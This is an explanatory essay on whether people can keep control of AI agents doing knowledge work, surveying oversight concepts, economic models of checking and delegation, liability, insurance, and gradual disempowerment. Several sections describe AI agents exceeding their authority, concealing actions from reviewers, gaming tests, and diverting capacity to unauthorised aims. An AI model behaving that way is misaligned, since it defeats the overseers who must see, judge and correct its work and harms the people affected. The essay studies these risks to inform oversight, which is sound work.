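# Can humans keep control of AI agents that automate most knowledge work?

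## What control over AI agents means and how it could be lost

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, accounts or machines. A chatbot can draft a letter for its user to send, while an agent can also send the letter, read the reply and act on it. The OECD post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy and use tools to reach specific goals. It uses the term "agentic AI" only for several coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it for long periods with little supervision.

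Knowledge work is paid work that mainly uses and produces information, such as programming, law, analysis and administration. Most of it is already done in software, so an agent with the right accounts can in principle take over a whole job, including its decisions.

Suppose a firm buys from several hundred suppliers. A clerk used to check each invoice against the order and the delivery note, query any mismatch, and submit the day's payments to a manager. Now an agent with access to the firm's mailbox, accounting system and bank account does the job. It matches the invoices, writes to suppliers about errors, updates the records when a supplier changes its bank, and sends the money. When cash is short, it also chooses which suppliers to pay late, a seemingly clerical task that determines which business relationships the firm is willing to strain.

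### Control as four abilities

The firm controls this agent to the extent that its people can do four things. They can see which invoices the agent paid, on what evidence, and which records it changed. They can judge these actions, which takes some knowledge of the suppliers and enough time to use it. They can stop a payment before it leaves or reverse it afterwards. And they can withdraw the agent's authority by closing its access to the bank and getting the suppliers paid some other way. The first three make up human oversight. Withdrawal is easy to forget because nobody does it on an ordinary day.

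Each ability is of little use without the others. A complete log of payments doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise a forged invoice, or who receives the log after the money is unrecoverable. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate human activity that combines monitoring a system with intervening when needed. They measure its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a sign-off that never changes an outcome is ineffective. They also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

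The overseer's state of mind matters too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and its situation), self-control and fitting intentions. A payments manager whose bonus depends on clearing invoices quickly may have all the necessary power and access but still lack fitting intentions.

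A broader account of control starts from the firm's goals instead of its software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writing on loss of control never defines control and tends to treat it as the ability to constrain an AI system. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to be achieved, and to reliably achieve them. The firm's goals are to receive its supplies and avoid paying for goods that never arrive, rather than to command software.

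Control in this sense has four requirements. First, the controller must be able to set and change goals, as when a firm decides in a bad month to pay its smallest suppliers first. Second, there must be a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention. Third, the controller needs enough "variety", the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for the range of available responses, to handle whatever the environment produces. A manager who can look into thirty disputed invoices a day no longer has enough when three hundred arrive. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system could do from what it will do. For example, a firm may have the staff to check large payments but have set its software never to refer any to them. Fourth, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. If a firm scores an agent by the number of invoices it clears per day, the agent may pay in full invoices it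 ought to dispute.

Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If a faulty agent scrambles the accounts, the firm no longer controls its cash, and neither does anything else. The drawback is that the definition is very broad. It also counts a lorry in a skid and a heating system too weak for a blizzard as losses of control. By design, it allows people to stay in control of what they care about while having no direct control of the AI. A firm whose suppliers were always paid correctly, by a process nobody there understood, might count as in control. The four abilities are a narrower standard and easier to test, since a researcher can count how many bad payments a reviewer catches, but the broader definition explains why a low count matters.

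Chin and colleagues also insist that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For agents in knowledge work, three levels matter. At the level of a single action, a manager can stop one payment to a suspicious account. At the level of an organisation, the firm can notice a pattern across thousands of payments, rewrite the rules and replace the agent. At the level of a society, where most firms, banks and ministries run such agents, citizens, courts and legislatures can still change how money and permissions flow. Control at one level does not ensure control at the next. One firm may be able to replace its agent with clerks, but a whole economy could not do so in the same year, because there would not be enough clerks. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions as AI replaces them step by step, is a concern at the level of a society.

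### In the loop and on the loop

Organisations usually describe their oversight arrangements as having a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the first person a gate and the second a switch. They point to a scale of automation long familiar to engineers, on which the computer at level five carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six gives the human a limited time to veto. A manager overseeing an agent's payments may see the same payments on the same screen at both levels, but if she is ill and does not respond, the payments are held at level five and go through at level six.

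A person on the loop can act at different times. She may watch payments as they go out, or audit them every Friday, in which case her corrections affect only later payments. Or she may set limits beforehand, such as a cap on any single payment and a rule that new bank details require a telephone call. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that intervening on actions as they happen or afterwards reaches its structural limits with agents. Baum and Laux name speed, opacity and scale as the likely reasons. Advance limits cover only what somebody foresaw, so Baum and Laux count them as human involvement on the loop only if people can review how the agent has behaved and revise them.

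Many real arrangements combine having a person "in the loop" with having one "on the loop". The firm might require approval for a supplier's first invoice and let the agent pay regular suppliers without asking. Neither term describes how well the person does the job. Someone who must click "approve" on every payment, and does so without judgement, is in the loop, but Baum and Laux say she is not an overseer at all. A well-prepared person on the loop may protect the firm better than she does.

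### Formal and effective authority

Economists had described that approving manager decades before there were agents for her to approve. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real or effective authority, which is actual influence over what gets decided. Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects whose payoffs neither knows at the outset. The superior learns the payoffs with probability *E*, at a cost *g*(*E*) that climbs as she investigates more. The subordinate learns them with probability *e*. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and his favourite is worth on average *αB* to her, where *α* runs from just above 0 to 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If she holds the right to decide, she can expect

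*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*).

In the first term, she is informed and picks her favourite option. In the second, only the subordinate is informed, and she approves whatever he proposes because choosing for herself might turn out worse. So the subordinate decides with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, even though she always keeps the right to overrule him.

If the payments agent is the subordinate and always has a proposal ready, *e* is 1. While the manager studies every invoice, *E* is close to 1 and the agent is only a fast clerk. If the volume grows until she can study only one invoice in twenty, the agent decides the other nineteen, though she still approves all twenty. If she stops studying them altogether, she keeps all her formal authority but has no effective authority, even though her job description may not have changed.

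She need not be lazy to check less. In the model she investigates up to the point where the marginal cost of learning equals (1 − *αe*)·*B*. This quantity shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed and as his interests come closer to hers, so she gains less from checking a better agent. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also reduce checking. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) asks how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low rate of error. The model assumes that the superior knows *α*. A manager who has stopped checking gets no new evidence about it, so if a software update makes the agent worse, she will keep approving its work because of its old record.

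Two features of the model limit how far it applies to AI agents. First, blind approval is sensible in the model because even a project that suits only the subordinate does the superior no harm. Where a bad payment costs more than a late one, an uninformed manager may do better to refuse, at least until the suppliers stop delivering. Second, the subordinate in the model is a person who cares about perks and a career. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) nonetheless applies the distinction to AI, because a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues instead that an agent has no interest of its own in gathering power, so real authority passes to the people who design and configure it. For the supplier payments, those people would be the agent's vendor or whoever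 in the IT department wrote the matching rules. This argument is persuasive as long as the agent does what its configuration implies, but one reason for oversight is that it might not.

Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, an arrangement close to a human on the loop. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior may review the matter later and call a halt, at a cost. She will do so only when the loss she prevents is larger than that cost. If recalling a payment costs the firm 300 euros in fees, staff time and goodwill, a sensible manager lets a 200-euro overpayment stand and reverses one of 5,000 euros. If the cost of recall rises above 5,000 euros, she keeps the formal right to reverse both payments but has no reason to use it, so she lets both stand.

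### From capable agents to costly withdrawal

A loss of control over agents in knowledge work would run through a chain of five links:

1. Agents become able to do the work.
2. Organisations deploy them.
3. People delegate authority to them, such as access to a bank account or the right to change records.
4. Human review thins out.
5. Withdrawal becomes costly.

None of these forces the next. The firm could own a capable agent and let it only draft payments for a clerk to send. Delegation also seldom happens at one identifiable moment. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes a gradual transfer of decision authority to agents in supply chains and treats that authority as a continuum. A firm may raise an agent's spending limit from 500 euros to 5,000 over two years without anyone proposing to hand over the company's payments.

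An agent's capability and deployment do not by themselves weaken any of the four abilities. Control is lost when delegation, review or withdrawal fails, which can happen in different ways. The agent may misbehave by exceeding its authority or concealing what it did from the reviewer. People may neglect their part and approve problems they could have caught. Or the firm may have come to depend on the agent, so that even a manager who sees what it does and dislikes it finds it hard to withdraw, because the clerks have left and nobody remembers which suppliers have special terms. These failures can make one another worse, since neglect gives misbehaviour time to spread and dependence gives everyone a motive to excuse it.

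Official definitions of loss of control differ in how far they cover neglect and dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) expressly includes people passively ceding control as well as systems actively undermining it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A firm that can switch off its payments agent, but could not pay anyone without it, arguably still has that ability, though the ability has lost most of its practical value.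 Barrett and colleagues borrow a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures of control instead of failures of parts. They stress that a system can become unsafe even when every AI in it operates exactly as its makers trained it, as could happen through neglect or dependence.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different steps in a loss of control. Economic models derive the conditions under which sensible people check less, but do not show whether those conditions hold in practice. Capability tests measure whether agents can do the work, not what organisations will let them do. Usage records can show how widely firms deploy agents, what permissions they grant and how often people interrupt the agents, though a record of a click on "approve" does not show whether anyone read what was being approved. Surveys can cover people whose software keeps no such records, but they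 rely on how carefully respondents believe they check.

Experiments on supervisors come closest to measuring review itself. Researchers plant the errors, so they know exactly how many each participant missed, but participants usually supervise for only an hour or two and have no career at stake. Tests of automated checking examine whether machines could supply the review that people cannot. Case histories from companies, governments, armed forces and financial markets can follow the whole chain in one setting, but they overrepresent failures because uneventful years attract little investigation. They are also the main source of evidence on costly withdrawal, because no experimenter can randomly assign firms to depend on an agent for ten years and then have them stop using it.

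## Economic models of checking and delegation

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager bears the consequences of her own decision to stop checking. An AI agent's mistakes can also harm people who had no part in that decision. If a payments agent leaks suppliers' bank details, the suppliers may lose far more than the firm does. Economists call such harm an externality, and it changes how much checking a sensible firm will do.

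In an invented example, a firm can have a person check an AI agent's output for $20, and the check always catches a fault. One output in a hundred is faulty, and a fault that gets through costs the firm $500 and other people $4,500. A check therefore saves the firm $5 on average (1% of $500) and saves society as a whole $50 (1% of $5,000). The firm skips the check because $20 is more than the $5 it would save. Over 1,000 outputs, the firm on average saves $20,000 on checks and loses $5,000 to faults, which leaves it $15,000 ahead, while outsiders lose $45,000.

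Skipping checks can also be right. If the agent improves until only 0.3% of its outputs are faulty, a check is worth $15 to society but costs $20, so even a planner who counted every loss would skip it. With these figures, the firm's interests conflict with society's only when the fault rate is between 0.4% and 4%. Below that range, the check isn't worth its cost to either, and above it, the firm gains enough from the check to pay for it voluntarily. To tell whether a drop in checking is a problem, one therefore needs to know how often the agent fails and who bears the losses.

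### Two cost curves and four zones

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy around this comparison. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.) They give every task two costs. The cost to automate it is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify it is

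checker's wage × feedback delay ÷ checker's experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes for events to show whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment in a start-up. The cost of verification rises in proportion to this delay because whoever signs off on the work remains answerable until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often predict the outcome, but experts also charge more. If a checker with twice the experience charges three times as much, hiring her raises the cost of verification by half. The formula does not include computing power, which lowers the cost of automation.

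A firm in the model automates a task when the agent is cheaper than a person's wage. It can afford to check the result when verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it would pay for the check. In the invented example the budget is $5 and the cost is $20. These two tests sort all work into four zones, shown here with illustrative tasks from the supplier-payments firm:

| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
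|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | *Safe industrial zone:* matching an invoice to a delivery note | *Runaway risk zone:* choosing a supplier for a ten-year contract |
| **Costly to automate** | *Human artisan zone:* persuading an angry supplier to resume deliveries | *Pure tacit zone:* judging whom to trust as a long-term partner |

The verifiable share is the part of agents' output that falls in the safe industrial zone. Catalini and colleagues also define a "measurability gap", which is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. The gap is only a rough gauge of how many tasks fall in the runaway risk zone. Suppose agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, but only 35% are in both groups. The gap is ten percentage points, but 25% of all tasks are ones that agents can do cheaply and people can't afford to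 check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can even be negative when some tasks are in the runaway risk zone. The gap becomes a better gauge as computing power grows, because agents eventually do everything more cheaply than people, and every task that people can't afford to check then falls in that zone.

The same problem arises in a single office with a fixed review staff. Suppose the reviewers can check 1,000 outputs a day and the agents produce 2,000, so half are checked. If output grows tenfold to 20,000, the share checked drops to 5% and the number of unchecked outputs rises from 1,000 to 19,000. If one output in a hundred has a fault, the faults that escape review rise from about 10 a day to 190. Doubling the speed of review would raise the share checked only to 10%. To keep escaped faults at 10 a day without more review, the agents would have to cut their fault rate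 to about one in 1,900.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms in this position to turn to sampling. Sampling preserves more control than one might expect from checking only 5% of outputs. A random sample of 1,000 outputs estimates the fault rate about as well when drawn from 20,000 as from 2,000, so the manager can still tell whether the agents' ordinary work is getting worse. But she can no longer stop most individual faults, and she will be slow to learn about rare ones. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 outputs, the agents would commit it about every five days, but her sample would turn it up only about every hundred days.

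### Why the arrangement may not last

This section has so far treated the supply of reviewers as fixed. Catalini and colleagues call the human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable because automation may also gradually shrink that supply. They describe two feedback effects.

In the "missing junior loop", agents take over routine work that helps people become experts. The model assumes that experience grows through routine work and simulated practice, and decays at a steady rate. It settles at the total time spent on both activities divided by the rate of decay. Suppose people spend 50% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and agents then take over four-fifths of the routine work. The total falls from 60% to 20%, so experience eventually settles at a third of its old level. If wages stay the same, the cost of verification triples. The decline is slow because today's seniors keep much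 of what they know. If experience decays by 10% a year, half of the decline takes about seven years. Catalini and colleagues point to falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations as an early sign.

The "codifier's curse" affects existing experts, who make their own field cheaper to automate by supervising agents. When a lawyer corrects an agent's contract or an accountant marks an error in its books, the correction becomes a record that the next agent can learn from. Experts as a group might gain by keeping their knowledge to themselves, but an expert who refuses to label data only loses the fee to a colleague who accepts.

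Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on what the equations leave out. In the model, time spent checking agents adds nothing to experience, so an accountant who spent ten years catching an agent's errors would learn nothing from them. That seems too pessimistic, though she might well learn less than by keeping the books herself. The codifier's curse also has a benefit, because records of past failures make later ones easier to recognise. Catalini and colleagues themselves count such records among the things that make checking cheaper. The same corrections can therefore push both cost curves down, and the theory alone doesn't establish which will fall faster.

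The harm that results is what the paper calls a "Trojan Horse" externality: output that passes the visible tests and uses up real resources but fails its purpose. Its size is

(1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*L*,

where *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the verifiable share, and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the agents keep to what people intended. With 100 units of work, a verifiable share of 0.4 and τ at 0.9, the harm is 6 units. If the work grows tenfold while the verifiable share falls to 0.04, it is 96 units, sixteen times as much, even though the agents are as well behaved as before.

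How much the firm will pay for checking depends on how much of this harm it must bear. If it bears none, it cuts its checking budget to the minimum, but if it bears some, the budget grows with the number of agents because more is at stake. Growth in agents' work therefore need not leave verification short of money, as long as firms pay for the damage. Catalini and colleagues only sketch this part of the argument and leave its full treatment to a later version of the paper.

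### The same conflict inside a firm

An employee who uses an agent may have less to lose from its errors than the employer does. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how often to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears the effort. When a check reveals an error, the worker must redo the task by hand. The employer has more at stake in the outcome and bears less of the effort.

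The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing, and a small change in conditions can switch the worker from one to the other. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A worker who is poor at spotting the AI's errors does best to do all the work by hand if the task takes 1.3 units of effort, but to delegate all of it and check none if it takes 1.5. That switch lowers the success rate by ten percentage points and the worker's value to the employer from about 7.1 to 4.9 on the model's scale.

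In this model, workers have no bias towards trusting machines, and the amount of work and skill stays fixed. The effort of checking and unequal stakes are enough to produce unchecked delegation. Workers who are good at spotting errors can become more valuable with AI, because they delegate and check. The model also gives a reason to distrust smooth trends, since an organisation might see careful work for years and then lose it quickly when a slightly better agent leads many of its staff to delegate without checking.

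### Prices that restrain agents

In all of these models, the agent is a machine that fails at some rate. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an agent whose aim differs from its owner's. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether ordinary market prices might keep such an agent in check.

Each firm in the model hands an agent an amount of computing capacity, *A*. The agent puts *b* of it into an unauthorised task and leaves *A* − *b* for the firm's work. A coding agent might, for example, spend capacity on getting software past its tests without making it do what the customer needs. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

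*m*(*X*)Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*).

Here Π(*A* − *b*) is the firm's profit, which depends on the capacity left for useful work and on wages and prices. The agent's score from the unauthorised task is *f*(*b*), which rises with *b* at a decreasing rate. *X* is the total capacity that all agents divert. As *X* rises, a common loss that destroys part of every firm's income, such as a failure of shared systems, becomes more likely. *m*(*X*) is the fraction of profit that firms can expect to keep given this risk, so it falls as *X* rises. The owner knows the agent's aim but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would add as much to its score as it would subtract from expected profit.

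Falling wages discourage agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. When agents divert more, firms want fewer workers at the going wage, because workers and useful AI complement each other. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms hire them all. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful capacity more profitable, so the agent, which cares about profit, gives up more by diverting the next unit. In Pinter's numerical example, diverting half of the capacity would lower output by 13% but make the last useful unit 74% more valuable. Scarcity alone would account for 59%, and the lower wage adds the rest. With several sectors, the prices of goods can also discourage diversion. If makers of electronic devices expand, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which gives an agent in the software sector more reason to do its job.

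The shared risk has the opposite effect, giving an agent more reason to divert when the others do. A common loss would destroy the firm's profit, but the agent would keep the score it has already earned. If every other agent diverts a great deal, the firm's future profit is probably lost anyway, so the agent gains little from useful work compared with diversion.

The same economy can settle in two very different states because agents' expectations confirm themselves. If agents expect little diversion, profits look safe and useful work pays, so they divert little. If they expect a lot, profits look doomed, so they divert a lot. In Pinter's example, agents in the good state divert about 3% of capacity and the chance of a common loss is about 14%. In the bad state, they divert 87% and the chance is about 99%. A third balance point, at 35%, is unstable because small departures from it grow. The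 example assumes a loss that destroys 99% of income. With milder or less likely losses, the model has only one equilibrium.

Pinter then lets firms pay for verification that makes the unauthorised task less rewarding, such as hidden tests of the agent's code. More verification need not raise welfare, even though firms buy too little of it in the invented example. A firm that verifies more gets more useful work from its agent at the going wage. But if all firms verify more, they compete for the same workers and the wage rises, which makes useful work less profitable and removes some of the expected improvement. Each owner ignores this effect and so overestimates what verification will achieve. Without any common risk, firms would spend slightly too much on verification. With common risk, verification also protects other firms, so firms can spend either too much or too little.

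Shifting money from AI capacity to verification has a clearer effect. If the shift is small and total spending stays the same, firms have less capacity but use it better, so useful output holds steady while diversion falls. Less diversion lowers the risk of a common loss, which in turn encourages more useful work. Welfare rises, provided that the economy starts from the firms' own best choices and the feedback through shared risk is not too strong. An actual firm may therefore achieve less by hiring reviewers while adding agents as fast as before than by adding fewer agents and spending the difference on review.

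Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, for plausible parameters for 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central answers put diversion at between 1% and 7% of capacity and the yearly chance of a common loss at between 0.1% and 1.3%. There was no second, worse equilibrium, and shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. This is weak evidence that agents behave well, because the AI models supplied the low level of diversion, which Pinter calls "largely an input". The calculation shows that the feedback is small if those inputs are right. The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, and in two of these the chance of a common loss was about 68% and 83%.

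### What the results rest on

Catalini and colleagues' result depends mainly on verification staying expensive. If better tools cut the price of a check in the invented example from $20 to $4, the firm would pay for it to get its own $5 benefit, and its interests would no longer conflict with society's. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press summary of the paper, describes the time a person needs for checking as fixed by biology. The paper treats this limit as less strict, because tools that make an agent's behaviour easier to read can shorten the feedback delay, and simulated practice can build experience. Some work, such as a mathematical proof, is also much easier to check than to produce.

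AI might do the checking as well. Catalini and colleagues accept that the cost of AI checking would fall with the cost of computing power, but they assume that an AI checker shares the blind spots of the AI it checks, so firms would become more confident without being any safer. If that assumption is wrong, the share of work that can be verified could grow as the amount of work grows. Much of the theory therefore depends on how well AI can check work, which only experiments can determine.

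If agents' fault rate falls as fast as their output grows, the number of faults stays constant, and checking a shrinking share of that output may do no harm. In the externality formula, this would appear as a rise in τ. Catalini and colleagues predict the reverse, because in their model agents drift away from people's intentions as the measurability gap widens. They assume this drift rather than derive it from how agents are built.

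Pinter's result depends on other assumptions. Wages restrain the agent only if it cares about the firm's profit, if labour and AI complement each other, and if it can foresee how its choices affect the business. An agent that valued only its test score would ignore wages. The bad equilibrium requires the common loss to reduce the score by a smaller proportion than it reduces profit. If both fell in the same proportion, the feedback would vanish. The model also assumes that firms can buy verification at a known, rising cost without needing experts who take years to train, so it does not cover a shortage of such experts.

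Catalini and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms towards unchecked work, while Pinter argues that prices restrain agents. They can both be right because they address different decisions. If useful work becomes more valuable, an agent might stop gaming its tests, but its owner might also deploy ten more agents without reviewing them. Even Pinter finds that firms in a one-sector economy install more AI capacity than is good for society. With two sectors, one of them may install too little.

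### Liability and insurance

The obvious remedy for an externality is to make the firm pay for it. If the firm in the invented example had to compensate outsiders for the full $4,500, each $20 check would be worth $50 to it, and it would check everything. Checking would break even if the firm expected to pay $1,500 per fault, a third of the outsiders' loss. But victims have to notice the harm, trace it to the firm and win compensation. If they succeed in 30% of cases, the firm expects to pay $1,350 per fault and still skips the check. Catalini and colleagues therefore want standardised incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit, so that someone can establish who caused the harm.

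Liability also fails when a firm cannot pay the damages it owes, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. Suppose the $4,500 is an average, and one fault in a thousand costs outsiders $4.5 million while the rest cost them nothing. A firm with only $1 million to lose faces an average liability of $1,000 per fault. The check is then worth $15 to the firm, so the firm skips it even if the law makes it liable for all the harm.

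Insurance could narrow this gap or widen it. Trout (2025) weighs two effects in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Insurance gives a firm less reason to be careful because the insurer will pay, an effect known as moral hazard. But it also gives the insurer a reason to prevent losses. The insurer can demand checks, monitor the firm, charge careless customers more, or leave part of each loss with them. Insurance reduces harm only where this pressure outweighs the moral hazard. If an insurer covers all harm to outsiders for a flat premium, the firm in the example again values a check at $5. The firm will check if the insurer takes more than $15 off the premium for each checked output.

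Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance is most promising for rare catastrophes that harm people other than customers, where ordinary market pressure is weakest. The argument applies more to the developers of the most advanced AI than to the firms that use agents. Even for these catastrophes, Trout does not expect the market to deliver the benefits of insurance by itself, and favours a narrow legal requirement to insure, ideally through a specialised insurer owned jointly by the developers. Catalini and colleagues add that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest systemic losses at all.

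Courts would find Pinter's common loss especially hard to handle, because it arises from the combined diversion of many agents and it may be impossible to trace any single firm's share. A charge on AI capacity would not require tracing those shares. But in Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge raises welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other, so a government would have to know which sector's growth reduces welfare.

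### Three predictions

Catalini and colleagues' account leads to three predictions that data could refute.

If the theory is right, a growing share of agents' actions will take effect without anyone checking them as agents do more work, even where mistakes could harm others. This would be wrong if firms expanded review as fast as they deployed agents, or kept agents out of work they could not check. If the unchecked share rose only in harmless or very reliable work, that would fit the theory's arithmetic but give little support to its warning.

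One prediction is that as agents take more actions, people will spend less time on each action they do review. Researchers would have to compare similar actions to test this, because an agent that splits one job into fifty small steps lowers the average review time per action even if nobody becomes less careful. If review time for payments of the same size and type stayed constant over years in which their number multiplied, that would count against the prediction.

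**The supply of trained checkers shrinks.** Fewer people in a given field should be able to find serious errors, and those who can should cost more to hire. A rise in the number of people who pass the same test with planted errors would refute this. This prediction best distinguishes the theory from the other models, because Huang and colleagues' workers and Aghion and Tirole's manager can also check less but don't lose the ability to check. It will also take the longest to test, since people who learned their trade before agents arrived will be at work for decades.

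## The argument that institutions stop serving people whose work they no longer need

The models in the previous section are about how closely people check the work of agents. People also influence firms and governments because those organisations cannot run without them. If the clerks who pay a firm's suppliers walk out, the suppliers go unpaid, so managers have to think about the clerks' pay and hours even in years when nobody strikes. Once an agent does the clerks' job, managers no longer have that reason to think about their pay and hours.

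In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this thought to whole economies, states and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work, taxes, consent and participation, and that AI could end that dependence. People as a group could then lose the means to steer the result even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think this gradual disempowerment could become permanent and even lead to human extinction. Extinction would require far more than the loss of bargaining power with which the argument begins.

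### Control by vote and control by being needed

People control institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose one product over another. They also have implicit control because institutions need them. A government that relies on income tax gains from a healthy and educated population, whatever its ministers think of the poor. Even a dictator needs police, who have families and can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people underrate implicit control because nobody has seen a society without it.

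In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people earn money by working, and their spending influences what firms produce. If AI does the work, most people will earn little to spend, and firms will produce for whoever has money.

A government could get its revenue from AI companies, watch crowds with automated surveillance and let AI draft laws too complicated for citizens to understand. Each change would remove one way that taxpayers, police officers or judges can now obstruct a bad policy.

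The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, spread and respond to ideas could keep such a creed alive. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, though they concede that it has done little harm. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

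In this argument, competition drives the replacement of human workers. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it all night, without the payroll taxes and safety rules that come with employees. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose customers to those that don't, and governments fear falling behind rival powers. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the replacement more likely.

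Firms may stop needing human workers suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how firms combine people and machines. In the model, if mixed teams work best, human employment changes smoothly as AI improves. If all-human and all-machine firms both outperform mixed ones, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the all-human firms at once. Wages may not fall in advance either. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, they rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it has taken over the last. Stable employment and rising wages would therefore not refute the argument, which makes it hard to test early.

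Losses in one domain then weaken protection in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of that money lobbying against rules that would slow it down, much as tobacco companies once bought influence over law and public opinion. Voters who might have resisted have less money and hear more of the company's case. Kulveit and colleagues argue that nothing about the links between business, politics and culture guarantees that a domain that serves people better will correct one that serves them worse, though they don't claim that influence always works this way.

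### What oil states can show

Since no country has yet stopped needing its people, Kulveit and colleagues turn to rentier states, whose governments are funded largely by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Rulers who do not tax their citizens face fewer demands from them, and can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem "the intelligence curse". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument as being that rulers whose wealth came from automation would have less motive to provide education, infrastructure or individual freedoms.

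The statistical case dates from *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), which compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule. Such comparisons can mislead. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before it exported any oil, so comparing it with Denmark is weak evidence of oil's effect. Authoritarian rule may also cause dependence on oil, because a dictatorship that scares off every other industry will have only oil left to rely on.

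Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid both problems by comparing each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. If oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic, or democratise more slowly, as its oil income grows. They found no systematic tendency of that kind. Andersen and Ross replied that the two centuries should not be treated as a single period. They argued that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over revenue that foreign oil companies had kept. The oil curse therefore remains plausible for some periods and places, but not as a general law.

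Much of this research asks whether oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies. Norway is a more relevant case for countries that are already democracies, where offices are now starting to use AI agents. Norway had an elected parliament and universal suffrage long before it found oil in 1969, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But its government still needs Norwegians to staff hospitals, serve in the army and pay income tax. Norway's history shows that strong institutions can survive a huge income that takes few workers to produce, but not whether they would survive if the rest of the economy needed few workers too.

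The oil analogy therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show how likely it is. It may understate the danger, since rulers funded by oil still have to recruit human soldiers and officials. But a government can seize an oilfield on its own territory more easily than the profits of an AI company based abroad, so a state funded by AI might have to answer to companies rather than to nobody.

The resource curse does not always make citizens poor. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Position* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Saudi Arabia, where the state has long paid for generous public benefits. Saudi citizens do lack political voice, and a state that lived on AI profits could similarly keep its people comfortable while ignoring their views.

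### Votes, shares and taxes

People would still have the vote, which could be enough to protect them. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they turn out at elections. This example is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and human officials still run the elections and pay the pensions. But it counts against any version of the argument in which only usefulness protects people.

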